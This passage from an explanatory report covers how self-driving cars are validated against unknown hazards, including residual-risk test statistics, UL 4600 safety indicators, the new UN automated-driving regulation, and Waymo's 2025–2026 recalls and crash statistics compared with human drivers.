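The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. A robotaxi crash that Koopman and Widen describe shows how a scenario can move between areas. The car was following a bus with a joint in the middle. Its software detected both halves but tracked only the front one, and the car drove into the back half.

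If nobody at the company had foreseen this, the scenario was in area 3 until the crash and in area 2 afterwards. The engineers could then name the triggering condition, a jointed bus ahead, and the insufficiency, a tracking method that could discard half of a vehicle. They might change the software to track both halves, or make the car brake for any solid object in its path, regardless of the tracker's output. They would then test the change with buses of different lengths and at different angles. Once the remaining risk was acceptable, the scenario would move to area 1.

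The second fix is broader, since it would also help with trailers and towed cars, but it could make the car brake for objects that are not there. Werling and colleagues warn that reducing the risk in one critical scenario can increase the risk of false reactions throughout the drive. In a simplified example from their framework, engineers simulated an intruder in the car's lane and found that the risk depended mainly on the car's speed. They rejected a lower speed limit because drivers could then rarely use the system. They also kept a filter that delayed detection, because it prevented false braking. Fleet data showed that the intruders appeared when the next lane was congested, so the engineers limited how much faster the car could go than the traffic beside it.

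### Residual risk before release

To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, developers first choose a benchmark. They might require that the system prevent more harm than it causes, or that it be at least as safe as existing systems. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of a car whose automatic emergency brake activates for no reason, so that the car behind may hit it. The benchmark is the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, calculated by dividing the yearly number of such collisions by the distance all vehicles travel in a year.

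If A is the highest acceptable rate and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is worse than that, the car has to cover a distance of

−ln(α) / A

without a single unintended braking. Suppose the acceptable rate is one per million km and α is 5%. The required distance is then 3 million km, which is the same 3/T rule that applied to Boeing's batteries.

Good systems often fail this test. One that brakes needlessly half as often as allowed has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million km without an event, and one that is ten times better than required has a 74% chance. After a failure, the developers must start a new test rather than drive further, because repeated chances would let bad systems through. If the event could have been serious, they must modify the system first.

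Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce the test driving required. One uses the fact that most unintended braking harms nobody. If another car is close behind in one in ten cases, and its driver fails to avoid a collision in one in five of those, the system can brake needlessly 50 times per million km and still meet the criterion. This cuts the test distance from 3 million km to 60,000 km. But if drivers fail in two in five of those cases, the test accepts twice the intended collision rate.

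Another way is to test redundant parts separately. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Laplace's rule gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

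That reduction depends on assuming that the sensors fail independently, which 1,000 encounters cannot confirm. Even if no two sensors failed together in any of them, the 3/T rule would show only that joint failures happen in fewer than about 0.3% of encounters, and that limit is more than 250 times the calculated rate. Werling and colleagues call the example a first analysis, and their framework has a separate step for dependent failures.

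Betschinske and colleagues conclude that all ten approaches have substantial shortcomings and that none can fully replace road tests. They describe their ratings as subjective, and the car supplier Continental funded the work. They also note a practical compromise in a draft ISO document, which suggests that a car whose driver may look away needs about as much real-world test driving as one whose driver must watch the road. The distance formula would require an unfeasible amount of driving for the more automated car.

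### Estimating what nobody has seen

Distance alone doesn't show how many kinds of situation a fleet has yet to meet. The Good-Turing rule, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates this from the situations it has met only once. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual encounters and 120 of them are of types that occurred only once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is about

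120 / 10,000 = 1.2%.

To see why, we can pick one of the 10,000 records at random and treat it as if it had not happened yet. Its type would be new to the fleet only if no other record shared it, which is true of 120 records. At that rate, a fleet with 50 unusual encounters a day should expect a new type about every other day. This estimate needs only one list, with repeats counted, unlike the estimates that use two hazard lists.

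The rule does not account for severity. The 1.2% chance of encountering a new type could include both a man in a dinosaur costume on the pavement and a person lying under the car. If one new type in 200 is dangerous, the chance of encountering a new and dangerous type is 0.006% per encounter, but estimating that fraction requires more than data on harmless types.

The rule also assumes that the next encounter will occur under the same conditions as the last 10,000. A fleet that moves to a snowy city, or encounters a new kind of electric scooter, will see more new types than its records suggest. Werling and colleagues point out that automated cars may also change the traffic around them. The result also depends on how finely analysts classify encounters, as it does with exposure classes. Few types will be unique if analysts record only "animal on the road", but many will be if they record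 species, lane and weather. The count omits encounters that no sensor or person noticed.

### Ten types of hazard or 100,000

Koopman argues that a developer who fixes each hazard when it first appears may still fail to make a fleet safe if the unknown hazards have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the danger comes from a huge number of hazard types that are each very rare.

In two hypothetical worlds, unknown hazards cause one event per million km. The hazards are of ten equally common types in one world and 100,000 types in the other. In both, the fleet drives 10 million km, and the developer permanently fixes each type after it first appears.

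| | Ten types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Events per million km at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Expected appearances of each type, without fixes | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Types fixed after 10 million km | About 6 | About 10 |
| Events per million km afterwards | 0.37 | 0.9999 |

In the world with ten types, the chance that a type has not yet appeared is e^(−1), or 37%, so the expected rate falls to 37% of its original value. In the other world, the chance is e^(−0.0001), or 99.99%. The developer there has fixed more hazards but hardly improved safety, and the fleet would have to drive 100 billion km to bring the rate down to the same 37%.

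A developer cannot tell from the initial event rate which world a fleet is in, but the Good-Turing rule can help. Without any fixes, about 37% of the events in the first world would be of types seen only once, compared with almost all of them in the second. The developer has to keep counting situations after fixing the software for them, because each fix prevents a second failure. If the count included only failures, every type would appear just once in either world.

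The bleak result for 100,000 types also depends on fixing them one at a time. If each fix covers 1,000 related types, as a rule to brake for any solid object might, there are only 100 groups to fix, and the rate falls to about 90% of its starting level after 10 million km and to 37% after 100 million. This is a strong reason to prefer broad countermeasures, such as keeping a car still after a collision until someone has located the people around it. Real traffic presumably has some common hazards and many rare ones, so progress may be rapid at first and then slow down.

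### Generating scenarios instead of waiting for them

Developers can also look for rare situations in simulation, but random sampling is poor at finding hazards that occur only when several conditions coincide. If a robot gets stuck only when each of three boxes stands in a particular 1% of the floor, a random layout has a one in a million chance of revealing the problem.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models to direct the search for edge cases. One model reads the robot's requirements and a description of its surroundings, then writes a scenario with obstacles to navigate. A second model criticises the scenario so that the first can improve it. The program runs the result in a simulator and measures how well the robot performs. It then varies the scenarios that caused trouble or tries something different.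 Finally, it groups the results to identify the triggering conditions. The process runs on a laptop, and the researchers report that it found more edge cases and hazards than the methods they compared it with.

Such a search can move scenarios from area 3 to area 2 before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't show how often they occur. The program deliberately searches for scenarios that end badly, so their share of the total is not an estimate of risk on the road, and the Good-Turing rule does not apply to the program's scenarios. Hodge and colleagues also acknowledge that the description of the operating conditions may not capture every scenario. A model that works from that description may repeat its omissions.

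In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), who work for the self-driving truck company Torc, list 21 things that an automated vehicle must be able to do, such as merging onto a motorway or docking at a loading bay. They combine these with the conditions in which the vehicle has to do them, described in six layers that include road layout, other road users and weather. If each layer had only five settings, there would be 5⁶ × 21 = 328,125 combinations, even before anyone chose exact speeds and distances. They cite earlier research that found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios required statistically and the number that developers can compute.

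How developers summarise the results also matters, because an overall figure can hide differences between driving situations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested an NVIDIA driving model on 1,996 recorded clips, each with eight kinds of image disturbance. They measured how much random noise the camera images could contain before the model's planned path became more than 15% less accurate. Over all the clips, the limit was a noise level of 50. In four of the six driving situations with enough data, it was 70, the highest level tested. For steering around an obstacle, it was only 30, but that result came from seven clips.

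The situations that tolerated the most noise did not have the mildest failures. When a disturbance changed the model's explanation of what it was doing, 11.8% of cases at stop signals fell into the two bands with the largest changes of path, compared with 2.9% in ordinary lane keeping. The two NVIDIA researchers therefore argue that a single noise limit for each hazard is misleading. Their severity measure is only a proxy, because a large change of path may not cause a collision. Their noise limits are also uncertain, since stop signals kept the limit of 70 only 56% of the time when the researchers resampled the clips. Still, the results are a good reason to record frequency and severity separately.

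### Whether a specification can be complete enough

ISO 21448 accounts for possible gaps in requirements and calls for developers to repeat their analysis and tests as they find more scenarios. Koopman and Widen object that it is still based on the assumption that developers can make the specification complete enough before deployment to remove any unreasonable risk. With 100,000 rare types of hazard, no affordable amount of testing would achieve that.

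Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that any finite specification will leave out some conditions that matter. Engineers have to decide which conditions to include, but anything physically possible can happen on a road. Even on a motorway, where the typical conditions are well known, designers might overlook cyclists and pedestrians because the law bans them there.

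Werling and colleagues offer the best reply for quantified validation. They estimate how often each hazardous scenario occurs and how often each part of the system fails in it, including the uncertainty in both, then use simulation to combine these into an expected number of injuries. They improve the design until that number meets the criterion. They don't claim that their list of hazards is complete. They argue that building the car first and then proving its safety by driving would take a large fleet and many years. They also criticise ISO 21448 from the opposite direction to Koopman and Widen, because it calls for developers to break down a risk limit for the whole vehicle into requirements for its parts but is vague about how to do so.

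This reply is persuasive for the system it describes, which drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Such a narrow domain probably has far fewer types of surprise than a city, and low speeds make many of them less severe. The reply is less persuasive for a robotaxi. Werling and colleagues accept that developers may overlook a hazardous scenario and that the estimate would then omit its risk. Their calculation can therefore quantify uncertainty about the listed scenarios, but not about how many are missing. They rely on monitoring in service for the missing ones, and report that BMW's system is performing as expected, but give no figures.

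### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

UL 4600 requires a safety case made up of explicit claims. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), introduced long lists of prompts, or topics that the safety case should address. They serve a similar purpose to the guide words in a HAZOP. The third and latest edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added driverless trucks.

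UL 4600 also defines harm more broadly than ISO 21448. According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 21448 generally assumes that losses will come from crashes, whereas UL 4600 also counts damage to property, animals and the environment. Robotaxis can disrupt emergency work without crashing, for example by stopping in the way, and San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which they interfered with its work. UL 4600 also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards instead of judging each one separately.

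UL 4600 deals with unknown scenarios partly through safety performance indicators, which are quantities the developer measures to test whether claims in the safety case still hold. For the jointed bus, the claim might be that the software correctly locates the rear of the vehicle ahead. The indicator could be how often that position suddenly jumps by more than a metre, with a limit of once per 100,000 km.

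Suppose the fleet drives 300,000 km and records nine jumps instead of the expected three. If the true rate were at the limit, the chance of nine or more would be about 0.4%, so the claim is probably false, even though no car has hit anything. The engineers then review the recordings, find the buses, correct the software and revise the safety case. Beforehand, they only had to think of a claim that an unusual vehicle might violate, without having to think of jointed buses in particular.

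A count of label changes in Uber's software would have been such an indicator. But people don't measure claims they haven't written down, such as Boeing's unstated assumption about neighbouring battery cells. Broad claims, such as a limit on how often the car brakes hard near a person, help because many unknown causes can lead to a violation.

UL 4600 also lets the developer define acceptable risk in the safety case, so a company could choose weak claims or generous limits and then meet all of them. Koopman helped write the standard, so he is not a neutral judge of its merits. UL 4600's approach fits the heavy-tail argument better than a one-off decision at release does, but an accident will still be the first sign of some hazards.

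### Monitoring rules after release

ISO 21448 also requires developers to define a process before release for monitoring the system in service, which includes checking whether the estimate of residual risk was accurate. Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock to examine every case in which a customer's car abandons normal driving and brings itself to a safe stop. If such stops cluster on one stretch of road, BMW can switch the system off there.

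The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still in force, but ISO is revising it. The draft replacement, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, was at the working-draft stage in July 2026, which is early in the process.

A UN regulation from 2021 already requires monitoring for automated lane-keeping systems like BMW's. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved broader regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to monitor their vehicles' performance continuously, record safety data on board, and run an audited safety management system. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, the new UN regulation is number 185 and covers vehicles from light four-wheelers to buses and lorries.

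These duties do not apply yet. The UN's Secretary-General received the draft of Regulation 185 on 28 July 2026, and it counts as adopted only after a further six months in which countries can object, according to the official notice from the United Nations (2026). The regulation therefore cannot take effect before late January 2027, although UN News had expected it to enter into force within about a month.

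The new rules resemble UL 4600 more than a traditional vehicle test. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers must report "critical" and "significant" occurrences to regulators, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, which describes an earlier draft. How much regulators learn will depend on what counts as significant. If a manufacturer reports only crashes, regulators will miss the sudden jumps in tracking that come before those crashes.

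On 2 October 2026, the European Commission proposed changes that would define the classes of occurrence by objective, measurable criteria and require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Measurable criteria would make it harder for manufacturers to classify serious events as minor and would let regulators compare fleets.

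## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026: hazards found by the fleet

Waymo's recalls publicly document how in-service monitoring works for a driverless fleet, including what happens when a correction fails. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had cars making more than half a million trips a week by spring 2026. When it identifies a safety defect, it files a recall report with NHTSA, but the cars usually stay on the road because Waymo owns them all and can update their software itself, sometimes before it files. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes an early case in which the company updated the whole fleet by 12 January 2024 and filed the report in February.

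| Report filed | Vehicles | Hazard | State of the remedy at filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Minor collisions with obstacles in the road | Software updated |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | Software updated |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into floods on faster roads | Operation restricted, no final remedy |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Software update just starting |
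| November 2026 | 4,488 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | Freeway driving suspended, no final remedy |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off against a police officer's signal | Software updated |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the first of these, covers software older than the company's release of 7 November 2024. Waymo did not file the report until six months after that release. The company knew of 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*.

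### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, and wait until the signal ends. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that keeps the cars from obstructing "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. If the software calculated that the car might be in a bus's way, it moved the car on. The feature had caused no such trouble until Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The new method reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With it, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo was holding up the school bus, and the car drove past the bus.

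The mistaken assumption was that engineers could change the predictions without affecting how an older feature used them. Boeing made a similar mistake when it gave an unchanged sensor a new role in MCAS. Replaying recorded school bus encounters through the new software before its release might have revealed the problem, since the violations became noticeable within weeks.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. A safety performance indicator should work this way, by revealing a hazard before it causes a collision. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction that stopped the software from ranking the courtesy feature above the duty to wait. Police had issued 12 citations by then. NHTSA had opened an investigation in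 October, after a media report about a car that, according to NHTSA, came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus.

The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 that autumn, including one while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, five came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* dates five of the later violations to November and another to 1 December. Some of the cars involved in November may not yet have had the update, but Waymo says every car had it by 1 December.

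The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus pickup and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would. Waymo refused, saying it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB is investigating further cases in Austin, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026. In one January case, a remote agent wrongly told the car it could proceed, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an article on a news aggregator. If so, correcting the courtesy feature would not have prevented that incident.

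On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The update may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, whereas schools were open for about nine months between the update and the query. For example, if the update cut violations by three quarters, from 10 a month to 2.5, there would be 20 before it and about 22 after it. Growth in the fleet would increase the later number further.

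Even so, a car that still passes school buses has not received an adequate remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Citations are a poor measure because someone has to report or film a violation and the police have to act on it. The first case that Waymo's own monitoring found did not lead to a citation. Schools were also closed for part of the period.

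### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

In December 2025, a fire cut the power to part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. HeadTopics reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service.

A single dark traffic light is a familiar problem, and stopping at one is cautious. The failed assumption was probably that few cars would need help at the same time. If a crew needs 20 minutes to recover a stalled car, 63 stalled cars would keep three crews busy for seven hours. An analysis of one car cannot reveal this hazard, because the harm comes from many cars with the same software meeting the same condition at once. The fleet-wide recovery plans that the European Commission proposed in October 2026 would address this kind of failure.

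### Water the car detected and entered

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. WPXI (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek, where crews recovered it four days later.

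Waymo's engineers evidently knew about the hazard, since they had built software to detect it. The software detected the water, but the car's response, slowing down, was inadequate. Slowing down reduces dangers that grow with speed, such as losing grip in a puddle, but it does not help much once water is deep enough to float or stall a car. It also gives the software more time to assess the depth, but that helps only if the car then stops when the depth remains uncertain.

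A simple calculation shows when it should stop. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, D the harm from driving into deep water, and S the harm from stopping when the road was passable. Stopping is better if

p × D > (1 − p) × S.

If D is 100 times S, the car should stop whenever p is above about 1%. A needless stop is more dangerous on a fast road because the car behind may hit the stopped car. If that makes S ten times larger, the threshold rises to about 9%. This trade-off might explain why the defect affected only higher-speed roads, although Waymo's report leaves the cause field blank. For water that the software has already classed as potentially impassable, p should probably be above either threshold. The San Antonio car was empty, which reduced the harm, but the same software also drove cars with passengers.

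Waymo had an earlier warning on 4 April, when crews had to pull another empty Waymo out of high water elsewhere in San Antonio. The company's chronology of the defect begins on 20 April, perhaps because the street in the 4 April incident was slower.

### Narrowing the operating conditions

On the day of the accident, Waymo further narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This first remedy did not change how the cars responded to water.

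This kind of remedy can be fast, and it avoids new driving behaviour that could have side effects, as Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre did. Waymo applied it to 3,791 vehicles within hours, whereas the school bus correction took eight weeks from the first known case.

Restrictions work only if the company knows in advance where and when the hazard will appear. A burst water main on a sunny day, for example, would not trigger the weather controls. Restrictions also make cars meet the hazard less often without making them any safer when they do. Suppose the fleet would meet 20 impassable floods on fast roads in a year, and the weather controls and maps keep it away from 18. The rate falls by 90%, but a car that reaches one of the other two may still drive in.

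NHTSA did not accept the restrictions as the final remedy. In a letter headed "Remedy Not Supplied", it required an amended report from Waymo. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. This suggests that the April restrictions had not covered enough conditions, or that the problem was not limited to fast roads. HeadTopics described a technical fix as still in progress in November.

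### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on Californian freeways in November 2025. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which the company's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The software had not recognised the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

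On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones from an open lane into lanes under construction. In some cases the software had again failed to recognise the construction zone, but in others it had given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. A closed lane is often clear of traffic, so software that rates a collision with another car as worse than crossing a line of cones can select it as an escape route.

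In a bow-tie diagram, the April and May events would be separate threats leading to the same top event, a robotaxi among road workers. A barrier against driving up a closed ramp would not stop a car from swerving between cones. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that in May his car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones and gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it might already be inside a zone, which is sensible because the other measures could fail. Waymo also tracked planned closures more closely and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

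The remedy did not prevent further incidents in closed lanes. Eight occurred between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November alone, three cars entered a closed construction area on US 101 near Burlingame. The number of vehicles covered had grown from 3,871 in June to 4,488, and Waymo had expanded its Californian service area in August. The rate of incidents per freeway mile may therefore have fallen, but outsiders cannot tell unless Waymo publishes its freeway mileage.

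Such a fault is hard to confirm as fixed because the incidents come in groups. Waymo's spring report gives dates for 13 events within 37 days, but they all happened on three of those days, probably because cars with identical software met the same closures. If the 13 events were independent, the 3/T rule would require about nine days without an event to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. Counting each of the three days as one event raises that to about 37 days. The gap between the April and May groups was four weeks, which is long enough by the first calculation but too short by the second. Both figures are rough because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of that time and mentions other events without dates.

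### California's freeway ban

On 6 November, the day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were carrying out a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while someone clears debris. No sign announces a traffic break. Hogan, who had moved to California from elsewhere, was confused by his first one but still slowed down and stayed behind the police.

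California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. According to CBS News, the DMV stressed that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions taken after May. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban covers both testing and passenger service and will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults.

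Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed the recall for closed lanes. Its cars could still use ordinary streets. Rivers reports that the suspension was still the only remedy as of 30 November.

A freeway ban is easier to enforce than a restriction for bad weather, because the company knows exactly where the freeways are. As long as its cars obey the ban, they also pose no risk to road workers there. But Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that trips may become longer and more expensive. The ban may also move some risk to other roads, because a car that avoids the freeway drives more miles past schools, junctions and pedestrians.

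### An officer out of sight

The second recall filed on 19 November concerns a collision on 8 May 2026, at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the sequence of events from the recall report. The Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

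The car detected the signal and interpreted it correctly, but treated the instruction as lasting only while the officer was visible. In Tempe, Uber's software similarly discarded its record of Elaine Herzberg's movement when it reclassified her. In STPA, the Waymo car's error would count as a command that stops too soon, as would driving away from school buses too early.

The car also should have given little weight to the junction appearing clear. Officers direct traffic partly because they can see things that drivers cannot, and here a large object was hiding a vehicle. The car lost sight of the officer and relied on its own incomplete view.

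One fix is for the car to remember the signal until an officer releases it, but it could then wait forever if the officer had left. A time limit would prevent this. A 12-metre bus crossing at 5 metres per second blocks a line of sight for about 2.4 seconds, so a limit of 20 seconds would cover several buses in a row. If the car still couldn't see the officer after that, it could ask a remote operator before moving, though the operator may have a worse view than the car.

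The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes the remedy as an update that makes the cars respond better to manual commands. Waymo began installing it in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November. For the first known school bus case, the gap before the update began was about six weeks. According to AutoSpies, the filing came later still partly because Waymo and NHTSA were discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

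### Which of these hazards were unknown

Under ISO 21448, most of these cases would count as known hazardous scenarios. Waymo's software could already detect deep water, stop for school buses and obey an officer, so the company had clearly considered all three. Construction zones are common on American roads, and after the Phoenix incidents in April, Waymo had direct evidence that its cars entered them.

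The details were less predictable. Waymo probably did not foresee that a new prediction method would turn a courtesy towards buses into a reason to pass them, or that a passing vehicle would in effect cancel an officer's signal. These are unknown triggering conditions for known hazards. Of the freeway incidents, the traffic break comes closest to an unknown scenario, especially for engineers from outside California. But a rule against overtaking police cars blocking the road with their lights on would have been enough, even if nobody had thought of traffic breaks.

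A Waymo hit a girl near her school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The hazard was a familiar one, as she had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road between two vehicles. The NTSB puts the Waymo's speed at 17 mph and reports that it braked before hitting her. HeadTopics gives the limit as 25 mph and describes her injuries as minor. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 4.1 metres to stop from 17 mph but only about 1.4 metres from 10 mph, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act.

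The distinction affects what engineers should do next. More driving helps find unknown scenarios, but in the San Antonio flood the car had already detected the water. The engineers needed to test the whole sequence, from detection to a safe stop, at different speeds and with uncertain measurements. For the school buses, they needed to repeat old tests after each software change.

### A normal correction or an imminent hazard

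Waymo describes recalls as standard steps in validating and refining its technology, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026). The Washington Times reported that when Waymo announced the school bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Hogan expects Waymo to solve such situations one recall at a time, much as human drivers learn from experience.

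Finding hazards through the fleet has considerable advantages. Waymo found the first school bus case through its own monitoring, and it reported no collisions from that defect or from the closed lanes in autumn. It can also correct thousands of cars at once, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. The company claims a far lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers have. A company that never filed a recall might be monitoring its fleet less well.

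The DMV objects that the same hazard kept returning after corrections. Waymo's position is more persuasive for the officer's signal, where no failure of the remedy is known, than for construction zones, where the cars entered closed lanes again after two rounds of changes. If each recall removed one hazard for good, the fleet would become safer over time, even if slowly, but that argument fails when the remedy leaves the hazard in place.

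The lack of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. Eleven entries into closed lanes without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a collision per entry is below about one in four. Road workers bear most of that risk, and a low average crash rate across all of Waymo's driving does little to protect them. The DMV therefore had good reason to act before anyone was hurt.

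To lift the ban on driverless cars on freeways, Waymo has to produce evidence from those freeways. It told CBS News that it would continue testing there with specialists behind the wheel, who can stop a car from entering a closed lane and record the attempt. The number of different closures the cars handle in those tests will be more useful than the number of miles they drive. Waymo would need about 3,000 separate closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its software fails at fewer than one in 1,000, and any later change to the software could make some of that evidence out of date.

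## Waymo's crash statistics: how long a measured accident rate stays valid

In autumn 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an imminent hazard, while Waymo was reporting 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The ban is compatible with that figure, which is an average over city streets and reflects the cars, software and traffic of the past few years.

### The comparison with human drivers

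Waymo publishes its crash statistics on a data hub. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The crash counts come from reports that companies with automated vehicles must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic volumes in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Both rates exclude freeways and include crashes regardless of fault.

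| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 86% |

These intervals follow from the crash counts that the rates imply, such as about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. They allow for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the benchmark.

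The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, perhaps because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

Waymo's own researchers developed the method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that the study found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, the same reduction as in the latest data.

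The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of automated vehicles' crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. With only 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 60% and 76%. The paper is a preprint, and its judgements are subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash.

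### Objections to the benchmark

The two comparisons differ sharply for San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The studies cover different years and outcomes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests the 35% may simply reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. Waymo (2025) had already stopped displaying police-reported crashes on its hub, explaining that Californian records systematically omit crashes with only property damage. These omissions make human drivers look safer than they are.

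Waymo corrects its injury comparison for this kind of omission. It assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police, and raises the human rate to compensate. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

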